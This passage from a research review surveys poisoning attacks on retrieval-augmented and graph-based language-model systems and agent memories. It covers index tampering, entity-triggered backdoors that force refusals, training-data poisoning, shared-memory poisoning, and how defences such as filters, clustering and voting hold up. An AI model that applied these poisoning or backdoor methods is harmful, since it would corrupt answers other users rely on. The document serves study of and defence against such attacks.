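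It is also hard to see who would carry out this attack. Tang and colleagues describe the attacker with access to rankings as an external user of the service, but users who edit their own questions spoil only their own answers. To harm anyone else, the attacker must control something between the user and the system, such as a malicious browser extension. Deleting triples separately for each question requires an insider or a compromised part of the system.

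### Changing the index after it is built

*Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) describes an attack on the extra material that graph-based systems prepare in advance, including community summaries, the links that organise the graph and scores that help decide what to retrieve. The attacker can write to the stored index but cannot change the source documents or rerun the indexing. The attacker also has a set of typical user questions.

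To choose targets, the attacker finds the entities in each question and calculates the influence of every node v in the graph:

Influence(v) = Σ_q Σ_s 0.5^{d(s, v)}.

The sums run over the questions q and the entities s in each, and d(s, v) is the number of edges on the shortest path from s to v. Entities more than four edges from a node add nothing to its score. A node that one question names scores 1 from that question. A node that no question names, but that is one edge from entities in two questions and two edges from an entity in a third, scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. The method therefore finds nodes that are close to entities in many questions, even if no question names them.

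At these nodes, the attacker can insert false associations into summaries, add links to unrelated parts of the graph or change the scores so that important nodes rank below less important ones. An attack succeeds if the system gives a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly before. With Microsoft's GraphRAG, the best method in each test succeeded on 91.7% of HotpotQA questions and 88.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions. With HippoRAG 2, the rates were 88.2% and 94.4%. False links worked best in three of the four tests, and altered scores worked best in the other. Inserting false associations into summaries was much less effective on GraphRAG, with a success rate of 48.5% on HotpotQA.

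Park and colleagues stress how little the attacker has to change, but the amount depends on the system. The smallest share is 0.016%, or 49 of HippoRAG 2's 311,419 stored items. For GraphRAG on HotpotQA, one table gives 300 changes out of 6,328, or 4.74%, but the text gives 0.1%, or about six changes, for the same success rate.

Their figures for how many questions each change affects cannot all be right either. For HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA, they report 330 changes and 5.8 affected questions per change, or 1,914 in total, but they sampled only 1,000 questions from that dataset. Two of the other three results also imply more than 1,000 affected questions.

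Write access to the index helped the attacker surprisingly little. In the same tests, GRAGPoison, which needs only planted text, succeeded on 85.6% to 88.7% of the questions. It did slightly better than the new attack in one test and two to seven points worse in the others.

Park and colleagues point out that some systems store summaries in unencrypted files and do not check them for tampering. An insider or someone with a stolen database password could therefore alter the summaries, though Park and colleagues acknowledge that many deployments may not allow such access. Rebuilding the index from the original documents would also erase the attack, but it would not remove edits made to the documents themselves.

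### An entity as the trigger

The attacks so far in this section either target chosen questions or make answers worse in general. *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a backdoor that takes effect when a question involves a particular entity, such as Cornell University or Joe Biden. Phantom and BadRAG also use names as triggers, but their attacker has to find text that the retriever will return whenever the name appears. This is easier in a graph, because the retriever looks up the entity in the question and collects what is connected to it. It may therefore collect a planted node attached to Cornell whenever someone asks about Cornell.

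Lyu and colleagues attack systems that give the generator the retrieved part of the graph both as a written list of facts and as a soft prompt, a learned vector placed before the text as if it were an extra word. A graph neural network produces this vector by combining the nodes' embeddings based on how the nodes are connected.

The vector can protect the system against simple attacks. In a test with ten questions, Lyu and colleagues added a request for someone's personal information to the planted text. The generator's safety training should lead it to refuse such a request. Three systems that use only written facts refused to answer the user's question about Cornell's newspapers, while two systems with a soft prompt answered it correctly. When the researchers replaced the vector in one of those two systems with zeros or random numbers, it refused too. They conclude that the vector keeps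 the generator focused on the subject of the question.

BadSKP turns the vector against the system. To cause refusals, the attacker runs the generator on prompts that it reliably refuses and averages its internal state just before it responds. This average, h_adv, is the target. The attacker then changes the embeddings of the planted nodes to minimise

L = −cos(h, h_adv),

where h is the generator's internal state on a poisoned question and cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. The graph stores text instead of embeddings, so the attacker finally searches for words whose embedding is close to the one just found, with a small language model keeping them fairly fluent. The attacker can plant up to 15 nodes, each with up to 50 tokens of this text.

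With Llama 2-7B as the generator, the attack caused G-Retriever to refuse 93% to 100% of questions about the trigger entity, and GNP, a similar system, to refuse 70% to 88%. Attacks that worked only through the text caused refusals on at most 13%. Accuracy on other questions fell by at most five points.

The soft prompt's protection is less general than these results suggest. With other graph neural networks in G-Retriever, the simple planted request caused refusals in up to 62% of cases. When the goal was an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal, text-only attacks succeeded on 67% to 88% of the questions with GNP, nearly as often as BadSKP (80% to 91%). Lyu and colleagues say they count a response as a success if it contains a target phrase, but irrelevant answers have no fixed phrase, so it is unclear how they were scored.

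In a stronger version, the attacker also supplies the component that produces the soft prompt, as with the backdoored retrievers that victims download. The attacker trains this component so that changes that improve ordinary answers also preserve the backdoor. After the victim trained it further on clean data, the attack still caused refusals for 87% to 100% of the questions about the trigger entity.

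Even the basic version assumes that the attacker knows the retrieval method, the graph neural network and the exact generator. Lyu and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The assumption is plausible when a developer combines a public knowledge graph with freely available models, but much less so for a private system. Retrieval is also largely untested, because the attacker placed the nodes directly in the part of the graph already retrieved. In a full graph, Cornell University has many genuine neighbours, and the system would have to select the planted nodes over some of them.

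## When poisoned evidence becomes what the model believes

Researchers often describe poisoning as changing what a model believes. "Believes" can refer to four things, and the damage to each has a different remedy. Suppose a planted passage leads a system to answer that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes instead of 23. The answer has changed, and so has the generator's preference, meaning how much more probable it makes 24 than 23. The model's parameters have not changed. If the system is an agent that keeps notes between sessions, it may also have saved the false figure in its memory.

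| What "belief" can mean | How to measure it | Does a planted passage change it? | What reverses the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Read the response | Yes, while the retriever returns the passage | Deleting the passage |
| The preference behind the answer | Compare the probabilities of the two answers | Yes, while the retriever returns the passage | Deleting the passage |
| What the parameters encode | Ask the question without retrieved text | No | Further training, or going back to an older copy of the model |
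| An entry in an agent's memory | Inspect the memory | Only if the agent saves the claim | Deleting the entry |

One can write the preference as

D(q, c) = log p(true answer | q, c) − log p(false answer | q, c),

where q is the question and c is the retrieved text. The generator prefers the true answer when D is positive. A planted passage affects D only through c, so D returns to its old value as soon as the retriever stops returning the passage. D can also reveal damage that the answer hides. If a planted passage lowers D from 5 to 1, the system still answers 23 and the attack counts as a failure, but a second passage now has much less to overcome.

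### When training changes the preference

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) poisoned training data to change the models' parameters, which is a more lasting change. They took four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on text about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Each fact had a true answer (cheetah) and a plausible false one (tiger). The text imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic prose, and the share of it that gave the false answer ranged from 10% to 100%. They then measured which answer the models preferred with no passage in the prompt.

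When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55% for every model and reached about 64% for the largest. The abstract gives a rate above 55% for all shares of false text from 50% up, which does not match these figures. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming less sure. The switch tended to be sudden, and with only false text it came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

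The training text covered only the chosen facts, so these percentages are shares of the text about those facts. To change even a third of the answers on a subject, an attacker would have to supply about half of the new training text on it. That would be many pages for the capital of France, but perhaps only a handful for an obscure product.

Churina and colleagues looked for where the change happened using the logit lens, which estimates the answer the model would give if it stopped computing at a given layer. In a model with 36 layers, the false answer overtook the true one mainly in layers 25 to 36. They also copied the internal state of the clean model into the poisoned one at a single layer, just before it answered. This made the model prefer the true answer again in up to 56.8% of cases, but it helped less when the model's preference for the false answer was stronger.

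Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply after the training, although the abstract describes overall performance as intact. After more than 1,000 steps, the models' explanations broke down into repeated text and fragments. Training on true text alone lowered the HellaSwag score only modestly. An attacker who hid the same false claims in a normal training corpus might harm the model's other abilities less, but might also change fewer answers.

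### Is "belief" the right word?

Churina and colleagues define a belief as a learned preference between two competing factual answers. They state that language models lack cognition in the human sense, and they use the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated claims as truer, only as an analogy. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, use a stricter definition, counting an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it under every rewording of the question and rejects the alternatives. They warn that even a model that meets these conditions may simply be agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

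There is a reasonable case for the word "belief" because it distinguishes a model that consistently prefers a falsehood from one that guesses, which "error" does not. In *Layer of Truth*, the changed preference also affected the models' reasoning. When asked to reason step by step, models at an early stage of the poisoning produced several steps consistent with the false answer. People use "belief" in much the same way, for a stable preference that affects other reasoning.

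But people's beliefs do not usually depend on the language of the question. The poisoned models increasingly gave the false answer in English, while in Russian they were more likely to give an unclear one. The measurement also compares only two answers, so a model could prefer "tiger" to "cheetah" and still say neither. It tends to favour shorter answers too, because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Comparing the same pair of answers before and after training removes most of this bias, but the sign of the preference on its own may partly reflect the answers' lengths.

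For RAG, the more practical risk is that the word "belief" suggests permanence. A generator that answers 24 because of a planted passage will answer 23 again without it. "Belief corruption" is a fair name for the change if it means only that the system has switched which of two competing claims it treats as true, and if the writer says which of the four things changed.

### What decides a knowledge conflict

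A generator that reads a false passage often has conflicting information from its training, and which source it follows depends partly on the task. Sun and colleagues recorded each model's own answer to a question, then gave it a passage that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One question is about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's answer is a boulder from an asteroid, the plausible contradiction gives the cause as the gravity of Mars, and the absurd one gives it as a dance party.

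With the facts held constant, the effect of a conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge depended on the task. The effect was small when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but large when it was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. Under the opposite instruction, to use only the passage, accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. In both cases, the source the model was told to ignore still influenced its answers.

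An operator therefore can't rely on a prompt that tells the model to trust its own knowledge, and such a prompt would defeat the purpose of retrieval anyway. But the fall to 33.7% probably overstates how easily a planted passage can overturn a settled fact. Each question in the source collections has at least two acceptable answers, and the plausible passages were existing texts that supported one of them, so the model was often replacing one defensible answer with another.

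Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) provide better evidence on settled facts in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The test used 47,299 prompts on 218 countries and repeated a 2023 experiment in which models kept the learned answer more often for well-known countries. This familiarity effect appeared in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest at 32 billion parameters. Perhaps models trained on enough text store even obscure capitals firmly, or perhaps the word counts used to estimate familiarity do not match Qwen3's training data.

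Some apparent conflicts were not real because the model had never learned the correct answer. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not identify who wrote the books in the test, even without a false statement. A RAG system that answers from a company's private files has the same limitation, since its model has no learned answer to compare with the files for nearly every question.

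Larger models kept to their learned answers more often (rank correlation 0.53). The training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models 12.7 percentage points less likely to give the learned answer and Ministral-3 Instruct models 20.9 points more likely. An operator can't infer a model's resistance from its size or release date.

How the false text is written also matters. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-line statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the false answer became more likely in every model, by between 1 and 57 points, with a median of 19. This agrees with the DenialRAG tests, where removing the sentences that explained away the true answer weakened the attack. It may also help explain why systems that retrieved planted triples in *RAG Safety* often did not adopt them, since a triple on its own contains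 no explanation.

In some models, length alone may account for part of the effect. With Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the rate, by up to 39 points.

The wording of the question made the largest difference. Replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed Qwen3-14B's use of its learned answer by 95 points, with the false statement unchanged, though the abstract gives a maximum of 80. Most differences between rival poisoning attacks are much smaller, and researchers usually measure them with a single prompt template.

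### The learned answer is still there

If a false passage erased what a model had learned, the learned answer could not be recovered from the same model while the passage was still in the prompt. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, show that it often can be. They ran questions through a model alone and again after a false passage, and compared its internal states at the last token. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

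v = h̄(question alone) − h̄(passage and question).

They then changed the internal state h at one layer to

h′ = h + α · v.

A positive α pushes the model towards its learned answer, and a negative α pushes it towards the passage.

They tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages in which someone has replaced the true answer with a false one. With the intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave its learned answer to 56.8% of the questions, up from 33.7%, and Gemma-2-9B did so for 80.9%, up from 32.8%. Pushing Llama the other way raised its use of the passage's answer from 49.4% to 55.5%. In many cases, then, the model had given the false answer although the learned one was still available. In *Layer of Truth*, by contrast, repairing the answer required internal states from a separate, clean copy of the model.

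In the same tests, Llama followed the passage more often as evidence accumulated. When Lou and colleagues raised what they call external-knowledge strength from 1 to 8, Llama's use of the passage's answer rose from 49.4% to 73.5%, and its use of the learned answer fell from 33.7% to 17.1%. Even at the highest strength, the intervention raised use of the learned answer back to 47.9%. Without the intervention, Llama kept its learned answer on 42.6% of the easy questions but only 12.4% of the hard ones.

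This is not yet a defence against poisoning. The direction separates two sources of information, not truth from falsehood, so pushing every answer towards the model's training would also reject genuine updates. The intervention also lowered accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0% on four datasets when there was no conflicting passage. It requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of a commercial API do not have. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a useful control, not a complete account of how a model chooses.

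### Why five copies can outweigh the truth

Repetition should make a claim more credible only if the repeated statements come from different sources. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system starts with odds of 9 to 1 that *Chicago Fire*'s fourth season has 23 episodes rather than 24. It then reads five passages that give the number as 24. Each passage, considered on its own, is three times as likely to appear if 24 is correct as if 23 is.

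| Passages that say 24 | Odds if each counts as independent | Odds if all count as one source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 for the truth | 9 to 1 for the truth |
| 1 | 3 to 1 for the truth | 3 to 1 for the truth |
| 2 | Even | 3 to 1 for the truth |
| 3 | 3 to 1 for the falsehood | 3 to 1 for the truth |
| 4 | 9 to 1 for the falsehood | 3 to 1 for the truth |
| 5 | 27 to 1 for the falsehood | 3 to 1 for the truth |

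Five independent passages multiply the odds for the falsehood by 3⁵, or 243, and 243/9 is 27. The mistake is in multiplying the ratios when the passages are copies. For two passages E₁ and E₂, and with F for the false claim and T for the true one, the correct ratio is

[P(E₁ | F) / P(E₁ | T)] · [P(E₂ | E₁, F) / P(E₂ | E₁, T)].

If E₂ merely copies E₁, it is equally likely to appear whichever claim is true, so the second bracket equals 1. The bracket for each further copy also equals 1.

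This calculation explains why PoisonedRAG's five paraphrases are dangerous to any system that counts documents without checking where they came from. A generator does not perform the calculation, and these studies do not show that it weighs passages this way. Deleting exact duplicates would leave the paraphrases in place, because their wording differs. Counting all agreeing passages as one source would undercount independent evidence, because five reporters who each checked the network's records provide more evidence than one.

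Even the ratio of 3 for the first passage assumes that its author probably tried to get the number right. An attacker would write the same passage whichever number was correct, so if the system knew the passage was planted, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

### One message in a shared memory

Deleting a planted document may not end the damage if the system is an agent with memory, because the agent may already have saved the false claim there and can retrieve it in later sessions.

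In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) attack agents that store their memories in a knowledge graph shared by several users. The attacker has an ordinary account, cannot see or edit the graph, and sends the agent one message. The message contains a relation with the same entity and type as a genuine relation but a different value. In one example, the genuine relation is that increased nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of the drug rosiglitazone, and the planted relation is that it is not. The memory system stores the two together without resolving the contradiction, and retrieves both when another user asks about the subject.

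The attacker prepares the message in three steps, using public data and models as stand-ins for the hidden system. First, the attacker chooses an entity that future questions are likely to mention. Next, they choose a false value and find a relation type that the system will probably treat as the same as the genuine one. Finally, they search for natural wording from which the system will extract that relation.

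The main tests used Mem0, one of the memory systems that MemPoison also attacked, with GPT-5.5 both running the agent and extracting the relations. They covered medical questions, shopping and software tool use, with 113 poisoned messages each followed by five target questions. The attack succeeded on an average of 93.8% of the target questions, compared with 28.9% for a plain false claim and 43.5% for a version of GRAGPoison adapted to the same kind of access. Accuracy on unrelated tasks was 97.3%, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so an operator who watched only general performance would probably not notice the attack.

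The system stored the planted relation in 95.8% of cases and retrieved it into the agent's prompt in 94.8%. About 99% of the retrieved relations led to the attacker's answer. The test setup may have made this easier. The agent saw only relations from the graph, without the original messages. The memory held one genuine interaction about the target and up to 20 about other things. The planted message always came last, so an agent that favours newer information would have favoured the false value.

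Luo and colleagues varied the test conditions on a smaller sample, where the unmodified attack succeeded 91.3% of the time. The success rate was 90.0% with 40 unrelated interactions in the memory. It was 95.3% and 96.7% with other models running the agent, and 86.0% and 96.0% with other models extracting the relations. With Graphiti, another graph memory, it was 80.0% on the tool-use tasks. Rephrasing the message with a language model before storage did not change the average success rate, because the rephrased text still contained the same entity, relation and value.

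The researchers acknowledge that the attacker has to guess the target question and a suitable entity, and that they tested only one planted relation at a time. They also asked the target questions immediately after the planted message. The results therefore show that one user's message can change the answer another user receives, but not how long the effect lasts once users add more genuine evidence or correct the mistake.

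### What plain falsehoods do to a memory

ShadowMerge relies on a carefully structured message, but a much cruder attack can ruin an ordinary text memory. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) had a language model write short, ordinary exchanges that state something false, for example that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the correct number is 20. The attacker knows the question in advance and reuses its key words, but does not test or improve the text. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes Aegis, the memory system in the study, and many of his findings are unfavorable to Aegis.

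The tests used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in a long history of conversations. Adding three false exchanges per question, 1.2% of all entries, lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false entry ranked first for every question. Aegis screens new entries for hidden instructions and other suspicious content. It caught 83.2% of one set of malicious instructions in a separate test, but rejected none of the 360 false exchanges. They contained no instructions to detect, and a sentence about playlists, for example, contains no evidence of whether its number is right. The answering model could not have known the right number from training either.

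Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals or missing evidence rather than from answers that repeat the falsehood. Karunanidhi measures accuracy to see how useful the memory remains under attack, since a memory that no longer answers anything can also have a low attack success rate.

Aegis also has a second line of defence, which ranks entries partly by provenance. Leaving out some minor terms, the score of an entry is

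w_s · similarity + w_t · trust.

The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and text from untrusted channels, such as web pages and tools, has 0. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one if its similarity to the question is higher by more than

0.7 · w_t / w_s.

With the default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false entries were 0.32 more similar to the question than the genuine evidence, so these weights had almost no effect. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 increases the margin to 0.544. The table shows accuracy with the provenance term switched off and with each value of w_t.

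| Contents of the memory | Off | 0.15 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Poisoned, with many harmless untrusted entries | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No poison, but the genuine evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

In the last row, the higher weight kept the right answer from reaching the agent when it came from an untrusted channel, and the agent nearly always said it did not know. Anyone who could get genuine information labelled as untrusted could therefore stop the agent from using it. The 70.0% in the middle row also overstates performance, because the harmless entries never contained the answer, so removing them got rid of distractions along with the poison.

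Karunanidhi describes the higher weight as a hard filter in disguise, but it did not stop the attack. In the first poisoned test, false entries still made up 8.8% of what the agent retrieved, down from 20.0%. Their wording, which resembled the questions, helped some of them overcome a penalty that removed all the genuine untrusted evidence in the other test. He suggests capping untrusted entries' share of the results instead of lowering their scores, but he has not built or tested this. He also notes that he tested only one memory system with one retriever, and that an attacker who refined the text would do more damage.

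### Limiting trust by source

Nous, a memory system that Singh (2026) describes in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, uses provenance when it stores information instead of when it retrieves it. Provenance helps to decide how far each new statement changes what the memory holds. For each attribute, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a probability for every possible value. When a new statement arrives with reliability r, Nous multiplies the probability of the stated value by r, divides the remaining 1 − r among the other values as their multipliers, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The reliability is

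r = min(provenance, content).

Content is a score for how confident a statement sounds, and provenance is a limit set by the channel it came through. Confident wording therefore cannot raise a statement above the trust level of its source. The limit matters because the confidence score is easy to manipulate. False statements averaged 0.96 when they sounded authoritative and 0.25 when they were hedged.

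If there are only two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r), where r is the statement's reliability. A reliability of 0.75 gives the ratio of 3 used in the *Chicago Fire* illustration. A reliability of 0.2 gives a ratio of one quarter, so each such statement makes its own claim less likely. In Singh's simulation, four trusted statements established the true value, and an attacker then added false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table shows the attack success rate over 400 trials.

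| Memory | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trusts confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limits trust by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The memory that counts statements is not poisoned until the false statements outnumber the four true ones. This is the error in the repetition calculation. Nous avoids it without having to recognise copies, provided that someone has assigned the channel a low enough trust level. Singh reports that this protection works at trust levels up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

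That limit may be lower in practice. Singh's example of a stored belief, about someone's employer, has three possible values. The two that the statement does not support share 1 − r, so repetition starts to help the attacker once r exceeds one third.

The formula treats true corrections from a low-trust channel the same way. At a trust level of 0.3 and with two possible values, each correct statement multiplies the odds of the true value by 3/7, so repeating the statement makes Nous less likely to accept it. When Singh sent reliable corrections through such a channel, accuracy in his tests fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest test.

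These security results come from simulations and a small demonstration with a coding assistant, in which Singh assigned the trust levels himself. On LoCoMo, an existing benchmark of long conversations, the probabilities did not help. Keeping the newest value scored 72.5%, compared with 69.6% for the full system, because people in those conversations rarely contradict themselves.

The protection also disappears if a trusted tool repeats the attacker's claim, because the claim then gets the tool's trust level. In Singh's tests, this attack succeeded every time. The success rate fell back to 0% when the claim kept its original source's low trust level, but a real agent would have to preserve that level through every tool, summary and copy, and Singh has not built a system that does. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an agent's own summaries can hide a claim's untrusted source in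 the same way. An agent could read the planted *Chicago Fire* passage, save "24 episodes" as its own note and later treat that note as a trusted source.

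## Defences that judge retrieved passages

Aegis and Nous use a record of where a statement came from to decide how far to trust it. Many RAG defences use no such record and instead judge retrieved passages by their wording, or compare them with one another and with what the model learned in training. Each relies on the poison having some weakness, such as unnatural text or a lack of support from other passages, and an attack without that weakness can evade it.

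Much of the evidence comes from two comparisons. In the DenialRAG study, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences on six models and three datasets, against five attacks that each plant one passage per question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAG Security Bench, which covers seven defences and 13 attacks. The benchmark's published retrieval scores imply five planted passages per question, enough to fill the top five results. It uses a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, while Zhurekbay and colleagues count any response that contains the attacker's answer as a success.

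### Rewording the question

PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG put a copy of the target question at the top of the planted passage. In the simplest defence, a language model rewords the user's question before the search, so that the copy no longer matches it exactly.

Rewording does little, because a dense retriever compares meaning and the planted passage is still about the right subject. In the DenialRAG study, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 69% to 65% on average across all 90 combinations of attack, model and dataset. In some cases the rate rose, as it did for direct injection on Natural Questions with GPT-5.2, from 92% to 98%.

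### Filtering unnatural text

A perplexity filter removes passages that a language model predicts poorly. It can catch strings produced by swapping tokens, but not fluent prose written by a language model. For example, PoisonedRAG passages have an average perplexity of 70 and AuthChain passages average 33, so a filter with a threshold of 50 would remove the average PoisonedRAG passage and keep the average AuthChain passage.

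In RAG Security Bench, the filter left CorruptRAG's AK variant at 89%, compared with 88% without it. It did no better against white-box PoisonedRAG, whose optimised openings should be easier to spot. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute this to the corpus, where genuine texts from many sources differ so much that no single threshold separates them from poison. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) notes that a related defence, which measures the perplexity of fragments, has limited effect on technical documents. One likely reason is that part numbers and formulas are also hard to predict.

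Another filter flags unusually long embedding vectors, because a longer vector can score higher when the retriever ranks by inner product. It also had almost no effect in the benchmark, but the retriever there used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so attackers had no reason to produce long vectors.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that uses retrieval scores instead of the text and makes the system abstain when those scores look suspicious. It stopped 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when one PoisonedRAG passage was retrieved, but none when five were. The detector depends on most of the retrieved passages being genuine.

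### Telling the generator to be sceptical

The benchmark's version of InstructRAG prompts the generator to explain how the passages lead to its answer, judge whether they are useful, and answer from its own knowledge if they are not. In the original method, described in *InstructRAG* (2024), a language model also writes explanations that separate useful passages from noise, and these explanations become examples or training data for the generator. The DenialRAG study describes only sceptical instructions, so its results may understate what the full method can do.

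Sceptical instructions help only if the generator can follow them and has some basis for doubting the passage. Across the five attacks and three datasets, InstructRAG cut the average ASR from 73% to 20% with GPT-5.2, but only from 74% to 70% with Mistral-7B. The effect also depends on the planted text. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, InstructRAG cut the ASR of direct injection from 86% to 25%, but that of DenialRAG only from 84% to 46%. DenialRAG's passages explain why other sources are wrong, which gives the generator an argument to cite when the prompt asks for its reasoning.

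A badly designed warning can make a poisoning attack more effective. Dahal and Xiong instructed Llama-3-8B to be careful about unreliable evidence, then used a language model to judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. With one planted passage, the share of responses that did so rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They do not isolate the cause, but a general warning does not identify the bad passage, so the generator may have given less weight to the genuine ones.

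### Clustering passages and checking them

TrustRAG works in two stages. According to *TrustRAG* (2025), passages written by the same attack tend to have similar embeddings. The first stage therefore uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups, and removes a group that is suspiciously dense. If only one passage is poisoned, there is no dense group, and the first stage is meant to keep every passage, including the poisoned one. The second stage compares the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge.

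With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, TrustRAG cut the attack success rate of CorruptRAG's AK variant from 88% to 4% in RAG Security Bench, where five planted passages resembled one another. In the DenialRAG study, where the attacker planted only one passage, it cut the rate from 79% to 66%. This contrast fits TrustRAG's design, though differences in scoring probably account for part of the gap.

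Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that TrustRAG is less effective when the planted passage explains why it conflicts with what the model learned. Their results support this only partly. TrustRAG cut the average attack success rate of DenialRAG, which explains the conflict in detail, from 76% to 44%, the largest drop of any attack. The average for PoisonedRAG, which offers no explanation, fell only from 53% to 50%.

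Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that TrustRAG lowered accuracy by more than 20% in most settings compared with an ordinary, unattacked system. Its first stage often removed all the retrieved passages, even when every one was genuine. The model must then answer from its training alone, which may be enough for well-known facts but defeats the purpose of a system built on private documents.

### Answering from each passage separately

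*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which keeps a planted passage from affecting how the generator processes the others. The generator answers the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and the software combines the answers. DenialRAG's warning about sources that give 23 episodes is then much less effective, because the generator never receives it alongside the genuine episode list.

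In one version, the software counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. It then asks the generator for a final answer based on only the most common keywords, without the passages. A passage that repeats "24" fifty times still adds only one to that keyword's count. The other version combines the generator's predictions for each next token. If the software averages predictions from five passages, one planted passage can change any token's average probability by at most 0.2.

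The table works through a simple vote over five passages on *Chicago Fire*.

| Passages retrieved | Votes for 23 | Votes for 24 | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 genuine episode lists, 1 planted | 4 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| 2 genuine episode lists, 3 planted | 2 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 genuine episode list, 3 irrelevant, 1 planted | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |

The last row may be the most realistic. For most questions in RAG Security Bench's unmodified Natural Questions corpus, retrieval returned only one passage that supported the correct answer, so a single planted passage can tie the vote.

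RobustRAG's guarantee is a lower bound on the quality of the response. For a given question, it finds a value τ such that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that an attacker could cause by inserting up to k′ passages among the k retrieved. M scores the response against the reference answer a. If M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that no text in those k′ passages can make the system answer wrongly. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model, the corpus and the question, and can choose where the planted passages rank.

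RobustRAG's guarantee holds only for some questions and only up to a stated number of planted passages. Xiang and colleagues focused on one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. They could certify its answers for 38% of the questions. The other correct answers may or may not survive an attack. Certification also requires a reference answer, so it measures how often the method holds on a test set, and an operator cannot use it to check which live answers are safe.

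*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) changes the generator's attention mechanism, which controls how parts of the input influence one another. Unlike many earlier defences, this one needs no fine-tuning, extra components or filtering.

### What remains after the vote

In the DenialRAG study, RobustRAG lowered the average attack success rate from 69% to 19%, the best result of the five defences. With RobustRAG, the average was about 15% on Natural Questions, 11% on MS-MARCO and 30% on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, direct injection still succeeded 44% of the time and DenialRAG 42%.

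HotpotQA is difficult for this defence because its questions require combining two facts, which are often in different passages. If the generator processes each passage alone, it may never have both facts together. Larger groups of passages would let it combine them, but one planted passage could then spoil the answer from a whole group.

The attacks also may not have caused all of the remaining successes. Averaged over models and datasets, the five attacks had success rates of 53% to 76% without a defence, but 18% to 20% with RobustRAG. If planted text were still producing these answers, the stronger attacks would probably have kept some of their lead. Some of the remaining responses may contain the attacker's answer for other reasons, such as a chance match with part of another word.

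Dahal and Xiong provide some evidence for such a background rate. On HotpotQA with no poison, their cautionary prompt reduced the number of responses containing the attacker's answer by 13 out of 100, so at least 13 must have contained it without any attack or defence.

### Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

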